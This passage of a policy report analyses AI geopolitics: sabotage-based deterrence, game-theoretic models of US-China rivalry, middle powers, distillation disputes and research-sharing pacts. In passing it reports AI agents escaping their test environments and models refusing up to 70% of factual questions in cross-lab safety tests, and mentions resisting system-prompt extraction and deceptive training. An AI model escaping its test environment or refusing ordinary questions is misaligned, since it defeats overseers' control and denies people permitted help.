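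Slowing a leader takes continual effort, however. Suppose, as in the earlier model of the gap, that the leader makes 1.5 months of ordinary progress each month while the follower makes one, and ignore spillovers. To stop the gap from widening, the follower must keep the leader's research idle a third of the time. If automation raises the leader's pace to three months of progress each month, that share rises to two thirds. Disruption therefore works best before the leader has accelerated much, when the evidence that it is seeking a monopoly is weakest.

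The threat of a strike could also make the leading state hurry. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. A state that thinks it is a few weeks from that point has a strong reason to ignore warnings.

### Giving the leader a reason to stop

Rehman and colleagues raise a further problem, which is that a leader that obeys the threat and gives up its project loses about as much as one that ignores it and suffers an attack. To put this in numbers, let $V$ be the value of completing the project, $p$ the chance that a rival disables it, and $K$ any harm from the attack beyond losing the project. If stopping is worth nothing, racing is worth

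$$(1-p)V - pK.$$

With $V = 100$, $p = 0.8$ and $K = 0$, racing is still worth 20 to the leader. Stopping is better only if the attack does more than 25 in additional harm, or if the leader receives something worth more than 20 for stopping, such as a share in a joint project or a verified promise that its rival will also stop. A reward seems safer, since a more harmful attack is also more likely to bring retaliation.

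Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Such a rival would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, which would leave less for research. It might choose less risky methods if the riskiest ones triggered sabotage. And if it ignored several escalating warnings, others would have better evidence of its intentions. These benefits are much smaller than the benefit of preventing a monopoly, and the evidence of intentions would come only after several rounds of sabotage had damaged relations.

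The attacker must also be able to stop. If a leader halts one project and the sabotage continues, it learns that halting gains it nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja say the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone knows who carried out an attack. That may be true before an attack, but afterwards a leader that doesn't know who attacked it can't ask what would satisfy the attacker, and might retaliate against the wrong country. A threat meant to change a rival's behaviour therefore needs a private channel, a stated condition for stopping, and some way to verify that the leader has met it.

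Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary arrangement that would lead to verification. States are unlikely to accept inspections just because they are a good idea, but might prefer them to constant sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see an advantage in mutual deterrence, since it slows both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does. But because it could lead to military escalation, they are unsure whether states should pursue it.

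### Hardening the target

The recommendation to leave AI projects somewhat exposed to cyberattack and covert sabotage has drawn the most direct opposition. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the reasoning, if developers made their systems very resistant to both, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. A government that was alarmed but not desperate would then have no milder way to signal that.

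Mazarr wants the reverse. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and cooperate on dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind.
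- It disperses, hides and defends its AI infrastructure, and prepares the whole of society to withstand attacks and accidents.

Mazarr argues that nuclear peace held because neither side could gain from striking first, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes normal. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that attacks on it achieve less.

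The disagreement is mostly about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with years often passing between a discovery and its practical use. No country would then gain complete dominance at a single moment, so a follower would have no reason to attack. The main danger would be a series of separate incidents, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or systems escaping control, as when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. But small steps can still produce a large gap if they come quickly, so Mazarr's argument holds only if states turn new abilities into power much more slowly than developers produce them.

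If recursive AI improvement could not bring dominance within months, hardening a project is clearly better, since it protects against thieves and terrorists as well as rival states. If it could, a rival would see a hardened project as a protected site for building a decisive weapon. Even then, a project should not be left too exposed, because the defences that keep out a rival's saboteurs also keep out criminals who want to steal the weights, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. A reasonable compromise is to protect weights as well as possible and reassure rivals by other means, such as inspections of how developers use their largest chip clusters.

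### When sabotage is the equilibrium

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) uses game theory to study the same choice. In his simplest game, the United States and China each move once. They would get the most economic growth if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. The equilibrium is therefore mutual sabotage. The game has the same structure as the RAND prisoner's dilemma over speed, with sabotage in place of rushing.

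The payoffs below are invented to show how such a game works.

| Case | Both cooperate | Sabotage alone | Both sabotage | Sabotaged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Any sabotage adds a shared loss of 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| The shared loss of 2 happens anyway | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 |

In the basic game, each side gains 1 by sabotaging a cooperative rival and 2 by sabotaging a hostile one. Root then adds decisive "wonder weapons" and finds that they make the rivalry less stable. In the example, if sabotaging alone gave a country time to build such a weapon, its payoff would rise from 5 to 9, and the gain from breaking an agreement would rise from 1 to 5. Any penalty meant to prevent this would also have to grow.

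Root finds that repeating the game also makes matters worse, although repetition could sustain caution in the game over speed. The threat of punishment deters sabotage only if the victim can still punish. Suppose a country that sabotages a cooperative rival has a chance $w$ of gaining a decisive weapon, which gives it 10 in every later round. If it doesn't get the weapon, both sides sabotage each other and get 2 per round. The saboteur therefore averages $2 + 8w$ in later rounds, compared with 4 from continued cooperation.

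When $w$ is 10%, that average is 2.8. With four rounds still to come, the saboteur gains 1 at first and then loses 4.8, so it does better to cooperate. When $w$ is 40%, the average is 5.2, and the saboteur gains another 4.8 over the same four rounds. A longer future supports cooperation only when $w$ is below 25%. Above that, it gives the saboteur more time to enjoy dominance, and so a stronger reason to cheat.

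Finally, Root adds the cumulative danger from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to more actors, which could make cooperation against proliferation possible. In the second row of the table, any sabotage drives both programmes into secrecy and adds a shared loss of 2, so sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth 3, while cooperating with it is worth 4. Two governments that trust each other can then refrain from sabotage.

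*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about shared danger. It compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, $D$ the damage if it fails, and $I$ the cost of attacking. Striking pays only if the value of victory exceeds

$$\frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With $\pi = 0.9$, $I = 10$ and $D = 1{,}000$, victory has to be worth about 122 to justify a first strike. If $D$ is 10,000, it has to be worth about 1,122. More destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive because a government can avoid the damage by waiting. In the paper's AGI race, waiting doesn't help, because the rival will build the system anyway with the same chance of disaster, and the country that comes second gets nothing. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the decision to go ahead.

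In the third row of the table, the loss of 2 occurs even if both sides cooperate, so it cancels out of the comparison and the temptation to sabotage returns. Whether shared danger restores cooperation thus depends on whether a country's own restraint lowers the danger. A government that wants its rival to hold back should produce evidence that a second reckless project makes disaster more likely, which would achieve much more than repeating how bad the disaster would be.

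Pre-emption weakens even the favourable case in the second row, where a country does better to cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will strike is below one third. If a country that is struck first loses another 4, because the blow also destroys its ability to respond, that limit falls to one in seven. Much less suspicion is then enough to make each side attack, even though neither has become more aggressive. This is why Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and why protecting the ability to respond can calm a crisis even if it also makes sabotage harder.

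### The nuclear balance

Russia is the most worrying case for any theory of AI deterrence because it has a weak AI industry and a very large nuclear arsenal. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that Vladimir Putin, with little chance of getting superintelligence first, might threaten sabotage if the United States came close to it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such a state might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models. An agreement between the United States and China that ignored Russia might not reduce this danger.

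A leader would need extraordinary abilities to make a nuclear rival helpless. If the rival has 400 warheads, and an attack destroys 95% of them before launch and a defence stops 90% of the rest, two still get through. The attacker also has to trust both percentages without having tested the whole system against a real enemy. As long as this holds, a follower with a secure arsenal can tolerate second place better than is assumed in most arguments about AI deterrence.

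But the follower has to believe its arsenal is secure. If it suspects that AI could soon find its submarines or disable its command systems, it may keep missiles ready to launch on warning or let local commanders fire without orders. Both steps make an accidental war more likely, and a government might take them years before AI could threaten its arsenal. MAIM is exposed to both of the dangers that divide the contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues. States would have to make their threats during the ambiguous period before AGI, and they would have most reason to carry them out when the race was close. A leader that wants to avoid frightening its rivals could state publicly that it won't use AI against their nuclear forces and keep its AI programme separate from work on missile defence, though rivals couldn't fully verify either step.

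### States without a frontier developer

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), published at ai-scenarios.com, gives a very pessimistic account of everyone outside the two superpowers. It assumes that countries fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI and that the best AI also improves AI fastest. The leader then keeps extending its advantage until it dominates the world, a trailing superpower attacks it, or it loses control of its systems.

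In this model, a laggard attacks once it can see that it will lose, so predictable progress and visible programmes make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect visibility to calm the standoff they describe. The two views are compatible because the effect of visibility depends on whether the leader can still offer a halt or a share of the technology. Transparency is safest as part of such a bargain, because the rival can check that the offer is genuine. If the leader has nothing to offer, the rival learns only how long it has left before it loses.

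Middle powers can neither compete in this race nor stop it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within a few years. That may understate these countries' leverage, since the race could be decided within those years. A better reason to doubt their leverage is that Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, so they are unlikely to cut off the United States.

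The model also covers middle powers with nuclear weapons. They could threaten war over dangerous AI development, but their red lines would be unclear and they would have no smaller steps to take before war. Their remaining choice is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forces it to. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the wager succeeds 41% of the time.

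That calculation depends on the race having a winner. If several developers stay close, an ally can do well without its patron dominating anyone, and it can threaten to change suppliers. The model covers a future in which AI levels off in much less detail, but it does include the risk that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies. For a planner who expects several developers to keep competing, this slower loss of independence is probably the more relevant danger.

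The opposing case is that nuclear-armed middle powers could force the superpowers to cooperate. France and Britain could announce early that they would regard fully automated AI research outside a shared system as a threat to their survival. They would begin with trade restrictions, move on to sabotage if those failed, and consider military action only as a last resort. This gradual escalation answers the complaint that their threat is all or nothing. They would aim to create a joint institution that held most of the world's frontier chips at a few remote sites, developed AI there and shared the results. A minority of members could switch the chips off, so no great power could use a veto to protect its violations.

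The size of that minority involves a trade-off. In a hypothetical group of ten members who vote independently, each has a 10% chance of wrongly voting for a shutdown in an ordinary year. After a real violation, each has only a 50% chance of voting for one, because the violator pressures them.

| Votes needed | Chance of a needless shutdown | Chance of stopping a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 95% |
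| 6 of 10 | About 0.01% | 38% |

A low voting threshold is much better at stopping violations, but members would have to accept an occasional needless shutdown. In practice, their votes wouldn't be independent, because allies share intelligence and often vote together.

Supporters of a joint institution can point to the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority. France proposed it in May 1950, and the authority began work 27 months later, in August 1952. That was fast for a treaty, but at the pace METR measured, AI models' time horizons would grow about 180-fold over the same period.

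Pessimism about middle powers' threats is more convincing when one of them acts alone. Nuclear weapons are good at deterring attacks on the country that owns them but much worse at making another state give up something at home, as the United States found between 1945 and 1949. An American president might not believe that France would bomb a data centre in Texas. Trade restrictions would be a milder step, but Washington could answer with its own, and European economies depend heavily on American cloud services and AI. Several middle powers acting together would have more to offer or withhold. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up to the ai-scenarios.com model, recommends that they form a coalition through a binding agreement without waiting for the superpowers to join.

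Most middle powers are choosing less dramatic options, and many bargain for American technology, which the Trump administration markets as "sovereign AI". Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that partners can decide how they configure the systems and which rules apply, but the chips, models and cloud infrastructure remain American or under American control. In June 2026 foreign users lost Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks because of one order from the Commerce Department. A state that bargains for access should therefore ask for things that are hard to take back, such as chips on its own territory, and keep a second supplier.

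*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) says Europe needs "AI latency" more than sovereignty. The term comes from nuclear strategy, where a latent power has the skills and materials to build a bomb but hasn't built one. Europe would have AI latency if it had enough chips, researchers and energy to develop a strong model fairly quickly after foreign suppliers cut it off. This would cost much less than staying at the frontier. Latency is less valuable when AI progress is fast, because a country that needs a year to build a replacement could be far behind by the time it finishes.

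A group of countries could also build what Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls a "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese technology that uses open-source models and hardware from several suppliers. The members would have to agree on common standards and pool their purchasing power. If open models and fast followers stay competitive, many countries will have less at stake in who leads and will find second or even tenth place easier to accept. But most of the best open models in 2026 were Chinese, so the third stack would still rely on Chinese companies and on their continuing to publish their work.

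## Deciding what research to share and what to withhold

Rivals that refuse to work together still advance each other's research through publications, released models, shared tests and safety findings. This is indirect research cooperation. For example, a company publishes a method and its competitor uses it a month later, or it releases a model and a foreign laboratory builds on it. A government can encourage some of this cooperation and obstruct the rest, but it has much more control over some channels than others.

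| Channel | What passes | Usual delay | Who gains most | Can the sender stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods and results | Days to months | Anyone with enough chips to use them | Yes, before publication |
| Open-weight releases | A working model, usually without its training data | Hours | Developers short of computing power | Yes, before release |
| Staff who change employer | Practical know-how, including what failed | Months | The new employer | Partly |
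| Distillation | Answers, code and worked reasoning | Weeks | Followers | Partly, unless it keeps the model private |
| Shared tests and evaluators | Targets, and evidence of what is possible | Days to months | Developers with untested weaknesses | Mostly |
| Safety findings | Faults and ways to fix them | Weeks to months | Everyone whom an accident could harm | Yes, though silence may hurt the sender too |

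### Papers, released models and people

Spillovers narrow a gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a laboratory with less computing power can keep up: improving its algorithms and data faster than richer laboratories do, copying their innovations, or training on their models' outputs. Only the first could take the laboratory past the frontier, although copying may bring it close enough to move ahead later.

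Suppose the leader has nine times as many chips as the follower. If both learn on the same day how to get twice as much from each chip, the leader's advantage is still nine to one. But if the leader has been using the method privately, its effective advantage is 18 to one, and publishing the method cuts that in half. A leader therefore loses the most advantage when it publishes a method that it already uses and its rivals haven't worked out.

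Academic publishing continues despite the rivalry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most have no foreign co-author. Both countries benefit. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it possible to train much deeper neural networks, and developers everywhere adopted the design. Chan told Congress that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers of Chinese AI laboratories.

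A laboratory can delay a paper instead of suppressing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers on generative AI for six months. Since Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, a six-month delay protects most of a lead, unless a rival makes the same discovery in the meantime. But outsiders can't check a method they haven't seen, and some good researchers won't work where they can't publish.

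An open-weight release passes on much more at once, and its developer can never take it back. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* (aiproem), people familiar with Chinese laboratories say these laboratories catch up because DeepSeek releases a base model close to the frontier and the others close the remaining gap through post-training, the later stages that turn a general model into a useful assistant or agent. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but if it is right, China's many contenders are less independent than they look, and a decision by DeepSeek to stop releasing models would hurt other Chinese companies before it hurt American ones.

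Western developers learn from these releases too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, written from an investor's point of view, describes a Western laboratory that used Moonshot's open Kimi model in developing its own model, Inkling. This was legal, but the leading American companies' terms restrict using GPT or Claude in the same way. Sequoia finds it odd that Western developers may legally learn from open-weight models containing skills that Chinese companies allegedly extracted from American models without permission.

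Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from crashing. Wu Yonghui moved from Google to lead AI research at ByteDance in early 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. Nobody has measured how much such moves are worth. Employers can slow them with long notice periods, but California doesn't enforce agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. A government can restrict visas or foreign jobs, but this may drive away the researchers it most wants to keep. The effects of these moves can last for decades. Kai-Fu Lee, the first head of Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI more than twenty years after the laboratory opened.

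### The distillation dispute

Distillation requires only access to a stronger model, so a developer can do it without a publication or a defector. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. By February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan were using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating groups of AI agents, and training a smaller model to write them.

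Part of the attraction is that a team can pay for an American model to solve a hard problem once and then reuse the solution, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

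On 23 February 2026 Anthropic made the year's first detailed accusation, that three Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fudan University, 2026). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot. According to the same article, DeepSeek's use was so small that it would probably have a negligible effect on the company's next model, and one small team may have been responsible.

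The US government went much further on 8 September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It said the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale of the campaigns and to their concealment, including the use of "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy.

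The public advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI doesn't establish that distillation produced the R1 that shook markets. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the models they list as sources existed. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Later updates to V3 and R1 could account for some of the mismatch, and the agencies presumably hold classified evidence.

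The agencies' claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is easier to date. Because of the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 only from 9 to 12 June 2026, and then from 30 June at the earliest. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, according to scaling01, so it had at most about 19 days of access before the announcement. That is fast for a spillover, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in 19 days. Fable's answers must have gone into the last stages of training.

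This fits the account of a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data mostly as a "cold start", examples that get a model to the point where other training can work. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The developer adds that Chinese companies could pay experts in China to write the examples instead, and distil mainly because it is much cheaper and easier.

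The number of distilled tokens also isn't enough to show how much distillation helped DeepSeek. Even 15 billion would be about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. But a worked solution to a hard programming problem can be far more useful than the same length of ordinary web text, and developers use much less data in the later stages of training.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American companies that have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and of wanting a monopoly on computing power, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese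 companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the exchange came just before planned talks between the two governments.

The Chinese defence is right about the technique but leaves out the fake accounts. Moonshot publishes its weights and invites others to use them, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing models. In private the two governments were a little closer. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

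There is still disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, and Chan told Congress that it can improve a model only to a limited extent. The second view has better support. Distillation can't supply a 2.8-trillion-parameter base model or the chips to train it, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, which is hard to do by imitation alone. But distillation probably saves followers months of post-training work, which matters when the whole lag is about seven months. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 worried that relying too much on the method would leave Chinese developers waiting for other people's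 breakthroughs.

American companies can make distillation harder but can't end it while they sell access to their models. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly worsen the answers those accounts receive. Worsening answers could easily hurt honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are distilling, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 others, so more than nine in ten of the accounts getting worse answers would belong to honest customers. Keeping the best model private would work much better, but the company would lose the sales that pay for chips.

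### Tests, evaluators and safety findings

If a laboratory publishes a hard benchmark, its rivals learn which ability it considers important and can train their models towards that ability. Bucknall and colleagues add that the methods evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance can be useful in themselves. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. An outside evaluator who works with several companies could also carry knowledge between them, and fear of this was part of why Anthropic removed so much from METR's assessment.

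In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at resisting attempts to extract their hidden instructions. In a test of factual accuracy, they refused up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most measures of alignment, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks.

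The companies gave each other very little capability, since each used models that any customer could buy. They shared knowledge of faults that the developer's own tests might have missed. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms while preparing GPT-5, but it said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two companies could therefore keep this channel open during a commercial dispute. However, both were American, and neither had to consider that the other might use the results in a war.

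Safety findings are the kind of research a state may gain by sharing with rivals, because if a rival loses control of its AI, the damage may spread beyond that rival's borders. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state which solves part of the alignment problem and shares the solution can expect others to adopt it, and that sharing also signals that the state doesn't want a race. The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States explained the basic design to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, which it could do safely because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. In the 1990s it withheld more complex nuclear safety technology from China, because teaching someone to use it would have meant discussing the weapons themselves.

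AI safety findings differ in how much they reveal about a developer's models. A developer can warn in a paragraph that a particular training method makes models deceptive, but explaining how to prevent the deception may require details of the model's training, which the developer regards as its most valuable secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) studied role-played races to very powerful AI. Developers in these games ended up with unequal levels of safety, partly because some withheld research that might leak capability. Others ignored published research or had no time to adapt it to their own systems, so publishing a finding was not enough to ensure its use. The study still recommends that some actors fund safety research even when others use it without contributing.

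### What rivals can study together

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research two hostile states could do together. They consider four risks: the work might advance AI capability generally, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

| Area | Examples | Main danger | Bucknall and colleagues' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
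| Protocols | Safety frameworks, standards for reporting incidents | States bending the standards to suit their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or a shared group of chips | The same tools speed up ordinary AI research | Harder |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Revealing methods that improve models, or weak points in national networks | Harder |

Verification research is a good candidate for sharing because it confirms a claim instead of uncovering something new. Two governments can decide in advance exactly what an inspection will reveal, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did when they allowed flights over their territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying outsiders to find faults. The United States and the Soviet Union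 worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests while both were still building weapons.

Protocols are safe to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Each side therefore risks little by sharing them, but also learns less. A common definition of an AI incident would still have been useful in 2026, when each government had to decide how seriously to take the other's accidents. Standards for protecting model weights would help both sides against criminals and terrorists, provided the experts discussed general methods without revealing their own defences.

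Rivals can still cooperate in the two harder areas. They could jointly test whether models give false or biased answers, which reveals nothing about weapons, or study how well monitoring systems catch a misbehaving AI. Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later work, so their ranking is a guide to where to begin. Of the four areas, verification seems to offer the greatest benefit. In the repeated race described earlier, rivals stay cautious only if each can notice cheating quickly, and verification research directly shortens the time that takes.

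### Trading discoveries for restraint

A leader can also trade its research for concessions. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the political scientists Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager study a pact in which a follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

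No court enforces such a pact, so each side keeps it only while it prefers doing so to racing. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing. If both sides race, each also loses 10 through accidents. Under the pact, the leader is certain to come first, but it shares discoveries that are worth 25 to the follower, and it loses 25 because it no longer has them to itself. In an open race, the follower has a 50% chance of winning if the two are level, and that chance halves for every six months it is behind.

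| Gap | Follower's chance in a race | Follower's payoff: race or pact | Leader's payoff: race or pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 45% | 35 or 25 | 45 or 75 | The follower races |
| 6 months | 25% | 15 or 25 | 65 or 75 | Both keep the pact |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 2.5 or 25 | 77.5 or 75 | The leader stops sharing |

A follower one month behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up for a share of the leader's other work. A follower twelve months behind would gladly accept that trade, but the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries. Between these gaps, the follower is weak enough to settle but strong enough that the leader doesn't want to provoke it. With these numbers, the pact holds when the follower's chance of winning is between 15% and 35%, or a gap of about three to ten months.

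A different package would move that range. Discoveries worth only 10 would satisfy both sides when the gap is twelve months, but a follower six months behind would refuse them. The two governments could adjust the terms as the gap changed, but only within limits, because a leader that is barely ahead has few discoveries the follower lacks, and a follower that is far behind has little power to insist on anything.

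Paying the follower money instead of sharing discoveries can fail because either side may break the deal. Suppose a leader six months ahead makes regular payments and the follower stops its research. Six months later the follower is about twelve months behind, its chance of winning a race has dropped to 12.5%, and the leader saves money by ending the payments. The follower can foresee this, so it never agrees. One large payment at the start also fails, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the follower's knowledge growing, so it can still resume the race if the leader breaks its word. Stafford and Trager conclude that this threat lets a technology pact work in some cases where a promise of payment would not be believable.

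Their pact also doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. In the example, suppose a follower six months behind could run a small secret programme that raised its chance of winning by five percentage points, and so its payoff from 25 to 30. If the leader found out, the pact would end and the follower's payoff would drop to 15. The follower does better to keep to the pact whenever the chance of discovery is above one third. A larger programme would bring a bigger gain but would be harder to hide.

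The leader can cheat less visibly by keeping its best work secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that have agreed to slow down, and assumes that each company's new capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company that cheats gain a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive. A pact between the United States and China would therefore need some rule about models that companies use internally, even if both governments intended to honor the pact.

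Measuring the gap for such a pact is harder than the table suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes a follower's calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, from its catch-up time, how many months the leader could halt and still be ahead. The follower's threat depends on the catch-up time, which is longer for a follower that relies mostly on the leader's spillovers than for one that does its own research.

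The hardest part is finding a dangerous line of work for the follower to give up. The nuclear bargain relied on a fairly clear distinction between a power station and a bomb, and even that distinction did not always hold. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In AI, the discoveries worth offering in exchange, such as better training methods, are often the ones that would help a follower break its promise. A workable bargain might have the follower give up fully automated AI research in return for finished tools, such as medical models and repairs for shared software. Finished tools would be safer to hand over, but they would do less to preserve the follower's ability to resume the race, and that ability gives the leader a reason to keep its own promises.

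### An "AI cartel"

In their chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this same problem of separating safe uses from dangerous ones puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are so similar that an inspector would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart, and no government would allow that.

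One proposal is to make military AI distinguishable from other AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that set common standards for military systems, such as watermarks that others can check, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Rivals could then limit or monitor those systems without inspecting everything else. The cartel would not try to include every country. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, exclude companies that didn't meet them, and help members with the cost of complying.

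This would also make research easier to share, since a government that could recognise military AI would have less reason to obstruct civilian AI. The proposal is more realistic about motives than most because it doesn't depend on companies or states caring about humanity. Its weakness is that members of a cartel usually gain by cheating. A state that kept an unmarked military system would have an advantage over rivals who marked theirs, and that advantage would grow as the other members complied more fully. The papers and patents that Reuters reviewed point to another gap. If military researchers can train a defence system on answers from an ordinary commercial model, the distinction between civilian and military AI breaks down after the model leaves its developer's control. The cartel would probably work best for things that are hard to disguise, such as weapons hardware, and worst for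 general models.

### When sharing does more harm than good

Some people object that sharing research speeds everyone up. For papers on training methods, they are largely right. A leader's spillovers also keep its rival close, which may make the leader feel that it has to hurry. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines disclosing the capabilities of one's models to rivals as a separate danger. But secrecy doesn't slow the leader, and it can leave a follower with powerful systems and none of the leader's knowledge of how they fail.

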